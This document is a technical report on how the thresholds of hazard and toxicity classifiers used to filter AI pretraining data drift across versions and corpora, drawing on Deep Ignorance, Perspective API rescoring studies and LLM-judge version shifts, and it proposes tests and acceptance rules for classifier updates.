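A threshold on calibrated scores can express a judgement about harm. If leaking a hazardous document is k times as bad as losing a harmless one, the developer should exclude every document whose probability of being hazardous is above 1/(k + 1). The threshold of 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* would then imply that one leak is as bad as losing 94 harmless documents, which is a defensible view. Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 would imply that losing one harmless document is as bad as 15 leaks, which nobody building a weapons filter is likely to believe.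 The scores of Anthropic's classifier are therefore probably not calibrated probabilities for web text, and we can't tell from the threshold how cautious the filter is.

### Three ways to carry a threshold over

A developer who replaces a classifier has to choose a threshold for the new version. The three obvious rules are to keep the old threshold, exclude the same share of documents, or reach the same recall on a labelled set. In the invented example below, the old threshold is 0.5.

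| Document | True label | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hazardous | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| B | Hazardous | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| C | Harmless | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| D | Hazardous | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| E | Harmless | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| F | Hazardous | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| G | Harmless | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| H | Harmless | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| I | Harmless | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| J | Harmless | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The old version excludes A, B, C and D, which is 40% of the documents, with a recall of 75%. The new version is better at telling the two groups apart, since it gives the four hazardous documents its four highest scores, but its scores are lower overall. The three rules lead to three different filters:

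| Rule | New threshold | Excluded | Recall | Hazardous documents readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 0.50 | A | 25% | B, D |
| Same share (40%) | 0.25 | A, B, D, F | 100% | None |
| Same recall (75%) | 0.35 | A, B, F | 75% | D |

Keeping the old threshold can make a filter much worse even when the new classifier is better. Developers do this by default when they swap in the new classifier and leave the settings file unchanged. It is safe only if scores mean the same thing in both versions, and even calibration doesn't guarantee the same recall. For example, if 1% of a corpus is hazardous, a classifier that gives every document a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless, and it excludes nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

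Excluding the same share of documents works best in this example only because the old version happened to exclude as many documents as there were hazardous ones. If the corpus becomes more hazardous, the filter misses hazardous documents, because its recall can't exceed the share it excludes divided by the share that is hazardous. For example, if six of the next ten documents are hazardous, a filter that excludes 40% of the ten must let at least two hazardous ones through. If the corpus becomes safer, the filter has to discard harmless text to reach its fixed share.

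*Deep Ignorance* shows that the share of documents a filter excludes can change substantially when only the corpus changes. With the same keyword list, classifier and threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents but 2.02% of annealing documents, which include far more scientific papers. If O'Brien and colleagues had held the share at 0.94% for both, they would have let through more than half of the annealing documents that this filter excluded. A developer can avoid this by scoring a fixed sample of old documents with both classifier versions, setting the new version's threshold to exclude the same share of that sample as the old version did, and then using that threshold on the new corpus.

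The same-recall rule comes closest to what the developer cares about, but it depends on the labelled set. If the set contains only 100 hazardous documents, a measured recall of 95% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 91% or 99%. The set may also differ from the corpus, as Chen and colleagues suspect their synthetic test documents do. If the new version trained on some of the labelled documents, it will probably give the hazardous ones higher scores than similar documents it hasn't seen, and the developer will set the threshold too high.

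Even an accurate recall figure doesn't show which hazardous documents get through, or how many. In the example, the new version readmits document D, which is hazardous, but recall doesn't change because the new version catches F instead. And if the number of hazardous documents in the corpus triples, a classifier with a constant recall of 95% lets through three times as many of them.

Some services already support the recall rule. ORES, for example, scores wiki edits for vandalism, among other things. Wikimedia's *More better model information and threshold optimizations* describes how tools that use ORES can request "the threshold that gives 90% recall" instead of storing a number. When the model changes, a tool that repeats the request gets a threshold suited to the new model. The accuracy of that threshold still depends on the labelled edits used to calculate it.

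Another option is to convert the scores to a common scale. *Normalization Methods*, from the documentation of LM-Polygraph, a software library that measures language models' uncertainty, describes two kinds of conversion that would also work for hazard scores. One replaces each score with its percentile rank in a reference sample, which amounts to the same-share rule. The other sorts labelled examples into bins by score and replaces each score with the average outcome in its bin, which for a hazard classifier would be the share of hazardous documents. This makes the score interpretable, but it can change the order of the documents and needs enough labelled examples in every bin.

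Once the new classifier has scored a sample and a labelled set, all three thresholds are easy to calculate. If they are close, the choice between them hardly matters. If the unchanged threshold is far from the other two, that suggests the scale of the scores has shifted. If the same-share and same-recall thresholds are far apart on a fixed sample, the new version has probably become better or worse at separating hazardous documents from harmless ones, and somebody should read the documents that score between those two thresholds.

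### How much a threshold can change

The annealing data in *Deep Ignorance* contained about 89 million documents, and the keyword list flagged about 8.3 million of them for the classifier. The filter removed 4.96% of all annealing documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. The difference is about 2.6 million documents, all with scores between the two thresholds.

Dividing the threshold by 48 therefore multiplied the number of exclusions by only about 2.5. The scores must be bunched towards the ends of the scale, with nearly half of the flagged documents below 0.0105 and more than a fifth above 0.5. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 might therefore change very little, but at a threshold of 0.0105, a retrained version that lowered every small score slightly could readmit many documents. The number would depend on how many documents score just above the threshold,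 which the published figures don't show.

O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, which excluded about 5% of the annealing data, and limited their tuning to avoid overfitting. The 5% figure is therefore more useful to a successor than the threshold itself, if the successor filters a similar corpus. They also released a model trained on data filtered at 0.5 but left it out of their main results, so the effect of those 2.6 million documents on hazardous knowledge remains unknown.

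Chen and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.939 by filtering at several thresholds and comparing how much hazardous and useful knowledge the resulting models had. They picked a point where hazardous knowledge dropped and no useful ability fell significantly. This method measures the outcome that matters and doesn't depend on calibration. However, repeating it for every new classifier would mean pretraining more models, so a developer would probably do it rarely and use one of the rules that need less compute in between.

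### Perspective API: the same text, scored again

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and at its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. Its definition of toxicity covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that would probably make people leave a conversation. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above a fixed threshold, often 0.5.

RealToxicityPrompts, one of the datasets that depend on these scores, contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Researchers use it to test whether language models continue a text in a toxic way. Its creators picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. They published the dataset in 2020 with the scores Perspective gave at the time. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective for *On the Challenges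 of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023).

The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% drop, although the counts work out to 46%. About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and only 232 gained it. Two equally accurate but unrelated classifiers would have produced flips in both directions, so this was mainly a downward shift of the whole scale.

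In 2020, by design, a quarter of the full sentences scored at least 0.75 and half scored at least 0.5. In 2023, a quarter scored at least 0.5 and about half scored at least 0.25. To keep excluding the same share of this text, a user would have had to lower a threshold of 0.75 to 0.5, or one of 0.5 to 0.25.

Some of these changes corrected obvious false alarms by Perspective. The score for the start of a sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a definition of arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Among the prompts that gained the label, the biggest changes were in text with crude insults that the old version had scored at 0.3 or less. But Pozzobon and colleagues picked these examples because their scores had changed the most, and nobody labelled the other 10,000 by hand. Those other changes might be mostly corrections, or they might include many toxic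 prompts whose scores fell just below 0.5.

Perspective's scores for other attributes, such as threats and profanity, shifted by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues measured each shift with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance scores must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. It was 0.189 for threats, 0.097 for toxicity and 0.046 for flirtation. A developer with a separate threshold for each attribute could not have fixed them all with the same correction.

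Jigsaw had also changed the base model in the meantime. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers built on one multilingual model that reads raw characters instead of a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The new model may explain part of the shift, but new training labels could have had the same effect, and an outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell the two causes apart.

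### Comparisons between old and new scores

HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares language models on many tasks, used Perspective to measure how often models produce toxic text. It scored each model's output only once, when the model was added to the benchmark. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. The largest change was for OpenAI's text-curie-001, which moved from 35th to 23rd place, where 1st is the least toxic.

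The underlying changes were small. The toxic share for text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it twelve places in the ranking only because many models had nearly the same score. The least toxic models barely moved. Still, the same problem arises in archived corpora when a developer keeps old scores, adds new documents scored with a different version, and compares them all as if they were on one scale.

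Pozzobon and colleagues found larger changes in research on making models less toxic. One standard measure takes the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages it over all prompts. This average fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text for UDDIA, a method published a few months earlier, and Jigsaw announced nothing that explained the drop. The scores of competing methods also fell, but not in proportion, so UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had at publication.

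Researchers also often kept the published labels of the prompts and scored only the new continuations. This made models look less toxic than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both, because many prompts in the old "toxic" group no longer counted as toxic under the new version, and milder prompts tend to get milder continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring everything in a comparison, recording the date of each score, and keeping a fixed control set to detect changes.

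### What depended on Perspective, and its closure

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen were critiques. Of the rest, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter pretraining data. A pretraining filter with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have become more permissive between 2020 and 2023 with no change to its code.

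Hartmann and colleagues also object that researchers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the models trained on that data. If Perspective misjudges some kind of text, the error affects the corpus, and the evaluation can't reveal it because it repeats the same error. A weapons filter has the same problem if the developer checks the filtered corpus with the same classifier. At the same threshold, the corpus will pass regardless of what the classifier missed.

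Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with migration. The notice still gave that date in July 2026, and Hartmann and colleagues also cite it. After the shutdown, a developer who filtered an earlier corpus with Perspective can't run it on new documents. The developer can then let old exclusions accumulate, or review every disagreement between versions, only for documents whose scores they have kept.

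To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Developers can score the same snippets with a successor and compare the results. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, so users have to retrieve those from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. The scores also date from near the end of the service, so users cannot recover earlier versions' scores from them.

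Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for shared measurement tools. Five are technical (reproducibility, validity, attention to context, honest reporting of uncertainty and separate testing for each language) and five concern governance (independence, transparency, legitimacy, accountability and lasting funding). Reproducibility bears most directly on silent drift, because it would require providers to give each version a permanent label that users can cite and return to. Contributors to EleutherAI's evaluation software already do something similar, raising a task's version number whenever a change breaks comparison with earlier results. Hartmann and colleagues argue that no available toxicity classifier both pins its versions and states clearly what it measures. Their work is a position paper, and they have not built or tested a tool that meets all ten requirements.

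### What providers tell their users

Jigsaw did warn users that scores might change. Pozzobon and colleagues report that it announced some updates in an online group but said it could not notify users of every one. A developer who read this would know that the threshold might go out of date but not when.

OpenAI gives a more explicit warning about its moderation service, which is also free. According to a third-party copy of its guide, stored in May 2026, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". In its official guide, OpenAI lists filtering content among the uses for the results and directs users to a model called omni-moderation-latest. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this arrangement because the model can change without a change of name. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes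 earlier documentation that also told users not to interpret the scores as probabilities.

These warnings leave users to keep a labelled set, notice when the model has changed and choose a new threshold. A developer who filters a corpus through a hosted service over several weeks could get scores from two versions in a single run. Downloading a classifier and keeping its exact files removes this risk and preserves the old version for later comparisons.

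### How far the toxicity evidence applies to weapons filters

The basic problem is the same whether the scores measure insults or dangerous biology. For several reasons, though, the size of the change in the Perspective case is much less applicable to hazard classifiers.

By design, half of the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts scored above 0.5, so it includes far more borderline text than an ordinary web corpus. A shift that halved the number of toxic prompts there might change a smaller or larger share of decisions elsewhere. For a weapons filter, the number of documents near the threshold depends on the classifier and corpus, and developers don't publish it.

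Toxicity and weapons classifiers also need retraining for different reasons. Views of what is toxic vary between cultures and change over time, and Jigsaw was under pressure to stop its classifier from flagging harmless mentions of identity. Pozzobon and colleagues found that words such as "black" and "white" were common in the prompts that lost the toxic label. Whether a technical passage would help someone build a weapon depends less on changing social norms, so a weapons classifier might need fewer corrections of this kind. It will still need retraining as science and its vocabulary change.

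Mistakes probably matter more in a weapons filter than in a toxicity filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from earlier research, one of which had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning that taught it to comply with harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to mislead with examples in a prompt. They think this supports their view that filtering keeps out precise knowledge but does little about general tendencies. If so, a toxicity filter that becomes more permissive without anyone noticing may make little difference to a model's safety, but the same drift in a weapons filter could let in the knowledge it was meant to keep out. A single comparison of small models supports this idea but doesn't settle it.

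Large AI developers also tend to run their own classifiers for this purpose, as Anthropic did in its experiment. They can freeze a version and know when they replace it, so an unannounced update by an outside provider is less likely. They are still exposed to changes in the text itself, and to the mistake of keeping the same threshold by default after retraining.

### An unchanged classifier on changed text

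Even a frozen classifier with a frozen threshold can drift, because its decisions also depend on how the pipeline prepares each document and on what the documents contain.

The source of the text may change. *FinePDFs* (2025) reports that its team at Hugging Face had effectively exhausted the web pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and turned to the archive's PDF files for new training data. Text is harder to extract from PDFs than from web pages. Software may join two columns into one line, scramble a table or leave a hyphen where a word was split across lines. An exact-match keyword list will miss a term with a stray hyphen, and a classifier trained on clean text may give a garbled passage a lower score. PDFs also include many scientific papers, which made up most of what the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed from the annealing data. The new text could therefore be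 both more hazardous and harder to recognise.

Chunk length can change too, often because of a new base model. O'Brien and colleagues think ModernBERT did better than older models largely because it can read longer passages. One high-scoring chunk is enough to exclude a document, so harmless documents with more chunks are more likely to be wrongly excluded. If each harmless chunk has an independent 1% chance of scoring too high, the filter wrongly excludes 7.7% of harmless documents with eight chunks (1 − 0.99⁸). Halving the chunk length gives those documents sixteen chunks and raises the figure to 14.9%. Longer chunks reduce these errors but may dilute a short hazardous passage with harmless text, which could lower the chunk's score.

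Some classifiers ignore part of the text. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that its documentation didn't mention. If a change in text extraction added a menu or a cookie notice to the top of every page, it could push the relevant passage past such a limit, and the classifier would score the added text instead.

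The mix of languages matters because a single threshold can be too strict in one language and too lenient in another. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. If a developer added equal amounts of Hindi and German to an English corpus, the extra misses in Hindi and the extra false alarms in German might cancel out, leaving the total share of excluded text unchanged. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier was trained only on English, and a list of English keywords would probably let most hazardous text in other languages through without sending it to the classifier.

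Keyword lists also go out of date when names change. In November 2022 the World Health Organization recommended "mpox" as the new name for monkeypox. A list with only "monkeypox" still catches older documents but misses a growing share of new ones as writers adopt the new name. Under the two-term minimum in *Deep Ignorance*, a page that mentions mpox and only one listed term would skip the second-stage classifier and go straight into the training data, so improving that classifier would not help.

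Official renamings are easy to look up, but no single authority announces when researchers switch from one cell line, laboratory technique or brand of commercial kit to another. The sample of keywords that O'Brien and colleagues published also includes names of all three. A developer can find some of the missing terms by running the classifier on a random sample of documents that the keyword list did not flag, then reading the ones with high scores.

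## Testing a new classifier against the old one

A developer can catch many of these changes before a training run by running the same documents through both versions and comparing the results. No single comparison is enough, because a set of known hazardous documents can't reveal a failure on text that nobody thought to include, and a count of changed decisions over a whole corpus doesn't show which changes are mistakes. The procedure below combines five tests, ordered roughly from least to most effort so that a bad replacement fails early.

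### Five tests in order of cost

The developer starts with a regression set of documents that the old version excluded and experts have confirmed as hazardous. If the new version admits one of them, someone can examine it to find out why. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of this kind, including cases that failed in the past, that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. But a classifier that excluded everything would pass this test.

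The next test uses a control set, which also contains harmless and borderline documents. Its documents and human labels never change, and the developer rescores it at every update. *Who Drifted* (2026) calls this an anchor set, and Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar control set for toxicity scores. New data can change the scores in the corpus but not those in the control set, so if the control scores change, the classifier has changed. The developer should keep each control document both as an original file and as extracted text. If only the scores for the original files change, the cause is the text processing.

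The control set can also show what kind of change has happened. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight language models that graded research proposals. They distinguish two kinds of change. The developer can correct a shift of the whole scale by recalibrating, but no new threshold can undo a change in how the model ranks documents. In the worst case, the scores no longer separate good documents from bad ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 model calls to distinguish these cases, and would withhold any version that gives more than half of the control documents the same score. That rule needs a balanced control set, because even a good hazard classifier gives most ordinary web documents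 a score near zero.

The developer then splits the results by hazard type, language and document form. Suppose the new version lets through 12 of the 3,000 documents in the regression set, or 0.4%. If all 12 belong to a group of 60 exam papers in one language, it misses a fifth of that group. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found a similarly narrow change by sending the same Wikipedia articles to several models over time. GPT-4.1's refusals rose sharply for Israel-related articles, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's moderation service showed no such increase.

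The fourth test runs both versions, with their full pipelines, over the same archived corpus instead of the selected documents used in the earlier tests, and lists every changed decision. This can reveal failures on kinds of text that the test sets lack, and it shows how many documents a change affects. Estimates from small sets can be too high or too low. When Zhang and Yang compared two versions of Google's Gemma, the shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the control set but 0.11 on a larger pool. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it was 0.45 on the control set and 0.73 on the pool. A full run is practical for a small classifier. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

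Finally, experts read a random sample of the documents that the old version excluded and the new one admits. Only this test shows how many of the documents readmitted to the corpus are hazardous and how many the old version had flagged by mistake.

### What zero readmissions can show

Suppose the regression set contains 3,000 correct exclusions, chosen at random, and the new version excludes all of them. The true readmission rate could still be above zero. If it is r, a random sample of n documents contains no readmissions with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

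r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to an invented corpus from which the old version correctly excluded 2 million hazardous documents.

| Sample with no readmissions | Highest compatible rate | Readmissions among 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |

One readmission among the 3,000 would raise the limit to 0.16%. Splitting the set also weakens the result for each group. With 30 groups of 100 documents, a group with no observed readmissions could still have a true rate of 3%.

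The calculation applies only to a random sample of the old version's correct exclusions. Past failures and unusually dangerous documents belong in the regression set too, but the developer should count them separately because they aren't a random sample. The new classifier must not have trained on the test documents or close copies of them. O'Brien and colleagues, who rewrote scientific papers in other forms to vary their data, kept all versions of each paper on the same side of the train-test split.

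Building the set can take a lot of reading. If the old classifier's precision is 60%, experts have to read about 5,000 exclusions to find 3,000 correct ones. The audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found a precision of 2.7% for its top severity level, and at that rate experts would have to read about 111,000.

### Estimating readmissions from the changed decisions

Suppose the full run finds 410,000 documents that the old version excluded and the new one admits. Experts read 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and judge 20 to be hazardous. The estimated share is 2%, or 8,200 documents. For a share this small, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the usual plus-or-minus formula. With p = 0.02, n = 1,000 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

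[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 1.30% to 3.07%, or about 5,300 to 12,600 hazardous readmissions. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as much reading.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes, which can matter more. If reviewers flag a share s of hazardous documents, a share f of harmless ones and a share q of all documents, the true hazardous share is (q − f)/(s − f). With s = 90% and f = 1%, the 2% in the example becomes 1.1%, and the estimate falls from 8,200 to about 4,600. Having a second expert reread the 20 flagged documents would remove most false alarms and take little time. Finding hazardous documents that the reviewers missed is harder because it requires rereading some of the other 980.

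Sampling by category shows where the hazardous documents are. Suppose 40,000 of the 410,000 documents are technical pages, and experts read 500 of those and 500 of the rest. They find 100 hazardous pages in the technical sample and none in the other. The estimate for the technical category is 8,000 hazardous pages. But a clean sample of 500 is compatible with a rate of 0.6%, which would mean about 2,200 hazardous documents among the other 370,000. Before releasing a whole category after a clean sample, a developer should calculate how many hazardous documents it could still contain.

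The developer can also check the sample against the regression set. If the old version correctly excluded 2 million documents and the new one readmits 8,200 of them, the rate is 0.41%, and a random regression set of 3,000 should contain about 12 readmissions. Finding none would be very unlikely by chance. If none turn up, the new classifier may have trained on the regression set, the set may not be representative, or the reviewers may be flagging harmless text in the sample.

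### Hazardous documents that both versions miss

The regression set and the disagreement sample contain only documents that the old version excluded, so they cannot be used to measure how often both versions admit a hazardous document.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many animals they failed to catch. Their capture–recapture method would estimate the documents that both versions miss as

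(caught only by old × caught only by new) / caught by both

In the earlier example of 10 million documents, the two versions' errors were independent, and the formula correctly gives 3,800 × 4,800 / 91,200 = 200 hazardous documents missed by both. Now suppose the errors overlap as much as they did for the related image classifiers, with a relative negative flip rate of 30%. Only the old version catches 1,140 hazardous documents, only the new one catches 2,140, both catch 93,860, and both miss 2,860. The formula estimates that both miss 26, which is too low by a factor of 110. The more similar two classifiers are, the lower and less accurate the estimate becomes.

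A test set chosen by the classifier has the same flaw. For example, researchers have used Perspective for both filtering and grading. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their web text has this limitation, and they also tested on outside medical text and benchmarks.

To find these documents, the developer needs hazardous text that neither classifier helped to select, such as papers chosen by subject experts. A different kind of detector can also pick out admitted documents for experts to read, although it will miss some kinds of hazardous text too. Reading a random sample of admitted documents is unbiased but slow. Even with 2,860 misses in the example, an expert would find about one miss for every 3,400 documents read.

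### Evidence from language models used as classifiers

The closest published tests concern language models that classify or grade text under a fixed prompt. An early study, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024), tested four toxicity prompts on five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released between March 2022 and September 2023. The test data were 1,000 comments from news sites and other public discussions, of which 41 were toxic, and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, of which 74 were toxic. The study treated every pair of an older and a newer version as a possible update, which gave ten updates and, across the four prompts and two datasets, 80 comparisons.

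Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the comparisons where accuracy improved, at least one correct prediction was still lost. The results also depended on the test set. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on the comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on the GitHub discussions, so testing only on the comments would have missed the drop.

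Two of their findings matter for choosing which documents to review. In the GitHub data, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the set but 90% of the regressions. In a hazard filter, errors of this kind would let hazardous documents through. In 63.8% of regressions, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so a developer who reviewed only uncertain cases would have missed most of the regressions.

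The study is small and its models are old. Accuracy is also a poor measure for its comments dataset, because a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt that Ma and colleagues tested. Hazards are usually much rarer than toxic comments were in this dataset, so accuracy would be even less informative for a weapons filter.

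Newer models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human grades of how relevant a passage was to a search query with grades from successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Under a simple prompt, the regression rate was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but it got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version had got right.

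The 28.0% that Yu and colleagues report must be a share of all judgements, although they describe it as a share of the older model's correct ones. Accuracy fell by about 21 points from about 58%, and losing 28% of the correct judgements could have lowered it by only 16 points. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong about half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right.

The same update slightly improved accuracy under a more elaborate prompt that had the model grade each passage against a list of questions. So a developer who uses a prompted model as a hazard classifier needs to test the model and prompt together, and retest when either changes. These studies are weaker evidence about small fine-tuned classifiers, which don't depend on a prompt and are usually retrained on purpose for one task.

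### Why test documents must resemble the training data

A classifier can score well on a test and still fail to reduce hazardous knowledge when used for filtering. In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues tested a prompted Claude that had the best F1 score on synthetic documents, 0.96, but adding it as a second step after the small fine-tuned model left hazardous knowledge slightly higher than with no filtering.

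The increase may be noise, since the accuracies reported for the chosen filter have a margin of 0.4 points either way. The important result is that hazardous knowledge did not fall. A second check on flagged text can only release documents that the first classifier would have excluded, so Claude probably released much of the hazardous text that the small model had caught.

The synthetic test did not reveal this, perhaps because it was too easy. The harmful and harmless documents answered questions from different exams, so a classifier could have separated them partly by topic or style. Real web pages mix subjects, include hazardous passages in otherwise ordinary text, and discuss dangerous topics for harmless reasons. Claude also graded text written by versions of itself, which may have raised its score. Chen and colleagues also read samples of flagged text and found that the samples matched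 the target, but this checked only precision.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid this mismatch. Their expert-labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite each hazardous-proxy paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also added the web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. Even so, only 1,027 of the 10,809 proxy documents in their final test set came from the web, and the rest were papers or rewritten papers.

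The test is also limited because the keyword list had already flagged every web page in it, so the list could not miss any. Adding these pages raised the list's measured recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, the increase one would expect if it caught all 1,027. The high recall figure therefore applies to scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and doesn't show how well the list catches hazardous web pages that contain few or none of its terms.

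A better test set would start with a sample of the real corpus, including pages that the keyword list skips, and keep the menus, formatting errors and mixed topics that the classifier will encounter. Hazardous pages are too rare for random sampling to find enough of them, so the developer would have to add some from expert collections and find others with several unrelated search methods. Rewritten documents can fill gaps, but the developer should report results on them separately from results on real pages.

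### When to train a small model

Training a model on the filtered data, as Anthropic did, is worthwhile when the developer changes the classification method, adds or removes a filtering stage, or has few realistic labelled documents. It can also help when the regression set and the expert review give conflicting results. For a small change to a threshold, reading the affected documents takes fewer resources and is more likely to reveal a difference.

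The developer should train at least three models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one with no filter, one with the old filter and one with the new filter. Without the unfiltered model, equal scores from the two filtered models could mean that both filters work, that neither does, or that the models are too small to learn the hazardous material from any corpus. If the unfiltered model scores close to chance, the comparison is uninformative and the developer needs a larger model or an easier test.

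Each of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 GPU-hours to train, or five days on 128 processors. Even with models that large, benchmark scores are imprecise. An accuracy of 35% on 868 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points. In their experiment, the weak filter kept about 3.9 million more documents than the strong one in the final training phase, yet the model trained with the weak filter scored 1.4 points lower on hazardous knowledge. A model trained to check a filter could reveal that the filter had stopped working, as Anthropic's did, but it would almost certainly not reveal 8,200 readmitted documents in a corpus of hundreds of millions.

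### How test sets age

A fixed test set makes versions comparable, but it gradually stops representing the text that the filter classifies, because the corpus gains new topics, vocabulary and document formats that the set lacks. *DriftGuard* (2026) argues that harmful text can change within small subgroups, for example through new coded language, while the overall distribution of text changes only modestly.

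A classifier can do badly on one hazard, and later improve greatly, with little effect on its general benchmark score. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a safety classifier that the security company Sangfor uses to screen conversations with chatbots. On a scale of 0 to 100, the version released in March 2026 had an F1 score of 86.3 on Aegis, a general safety benchmark, but only 21.6 on a category of misinformation that it had not been trained on. Six updates later, the scores were 88.5 and 99.1.

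A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time a developer picks the threshold or training run that does best on the set, the choice partly reflects the quirks of those documents, and later scores on the set overstate how well the classifier performs. The developer can limit this by keeping part of the set unused until the final decision on an update.

The developer should keep the original test documents and add a dated batch of recent data at each update, because replacing the whole set would break the comparison with earlier versions. Each batch should be reported separately, since a single average would change whenever the mix of documents did. A classifier that does well on the original documents but badly on the latest batch has probably not kept up with changes in the corpus. If a new version does worse than the old one on the original documents, it is missing hazards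 that the old one caught.

### What a rule for blocking an update should state

The developer should write the rule for accepting a new classifier before seeing its test results, since it is easy to find reasons to accept one that took months to build. Ming and colleagues published a rule under which a new version goes into service if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the version scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. If it fails in any other way, the system tries training it further.

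The rule is clear and easy to automate, but a weapons filter would need a stricter one. A classifier with perfect precision and an F1 score of 95 misses 9.5% of hazardous documents, and if its score drops to 90, it misses 18%. The rule also compares each version only with the one before, so a classifier could lose 4 points on an old threat at each of five updates and pass every time, despite losing 20 points in total. Sangfor's scores on its earlier threats did not decline like this, but the rule would not have prevented it.

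A rule for a hazard filter should therefore cover the following:

- The measure and its limit. The limit should apply to the upper end of the interval. If the developer allows readmissions of up to 0.5% of 2 million correct exclusions, or 10,000 documents, the estimate of 8,200 would pass but its upper end of 12,600 would not.
- The groups. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, describe a regression test that fails if performance falls below a threshold, such as the previous version's score, in even one group of related cases. With many groups, chance alone will often trigger such a rule. If each of 30 groups has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise it 79% of the time. The rule should set a minimum group size and a tolerance, or require a second sample before a group can block the update.
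- The baseline. The developer should compare the new version with both its predecessor and a fixed earlier version, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed.
- Documents that must stay out. For the most dangerous material, a single readmission should block the update regardless of the averages.
- Unclear results. The rule should state how many more documents experts will read if the interval crosses the limit. In the example, they would need to read about 5,000 in total to bring the upper end below 10,000, assuming that the share stayed at 2%.
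- What happens next. The rule should name who can grant an exception and which filter the developer will use in the meantime.

The right measure also depends on the training plan. A limit on readmissions suits a developer who continues training an existing model. A developer who trains from scratch also needs to know how many hazardous documents only the new version excludes, which requires experts to review a second sample. Suppose the new version excludes 300,000 documents that the old one admitted, and experts find that 30 of a sample of 1,000 are hazardous. The estimates are then 9,000 hazardous documents newly excluded and 8,200 readmitted, a net gain of 800. But the 95% margin of error on that difference is about ±4,800, so the developer can't tell from these samples whether the update is an improvement.

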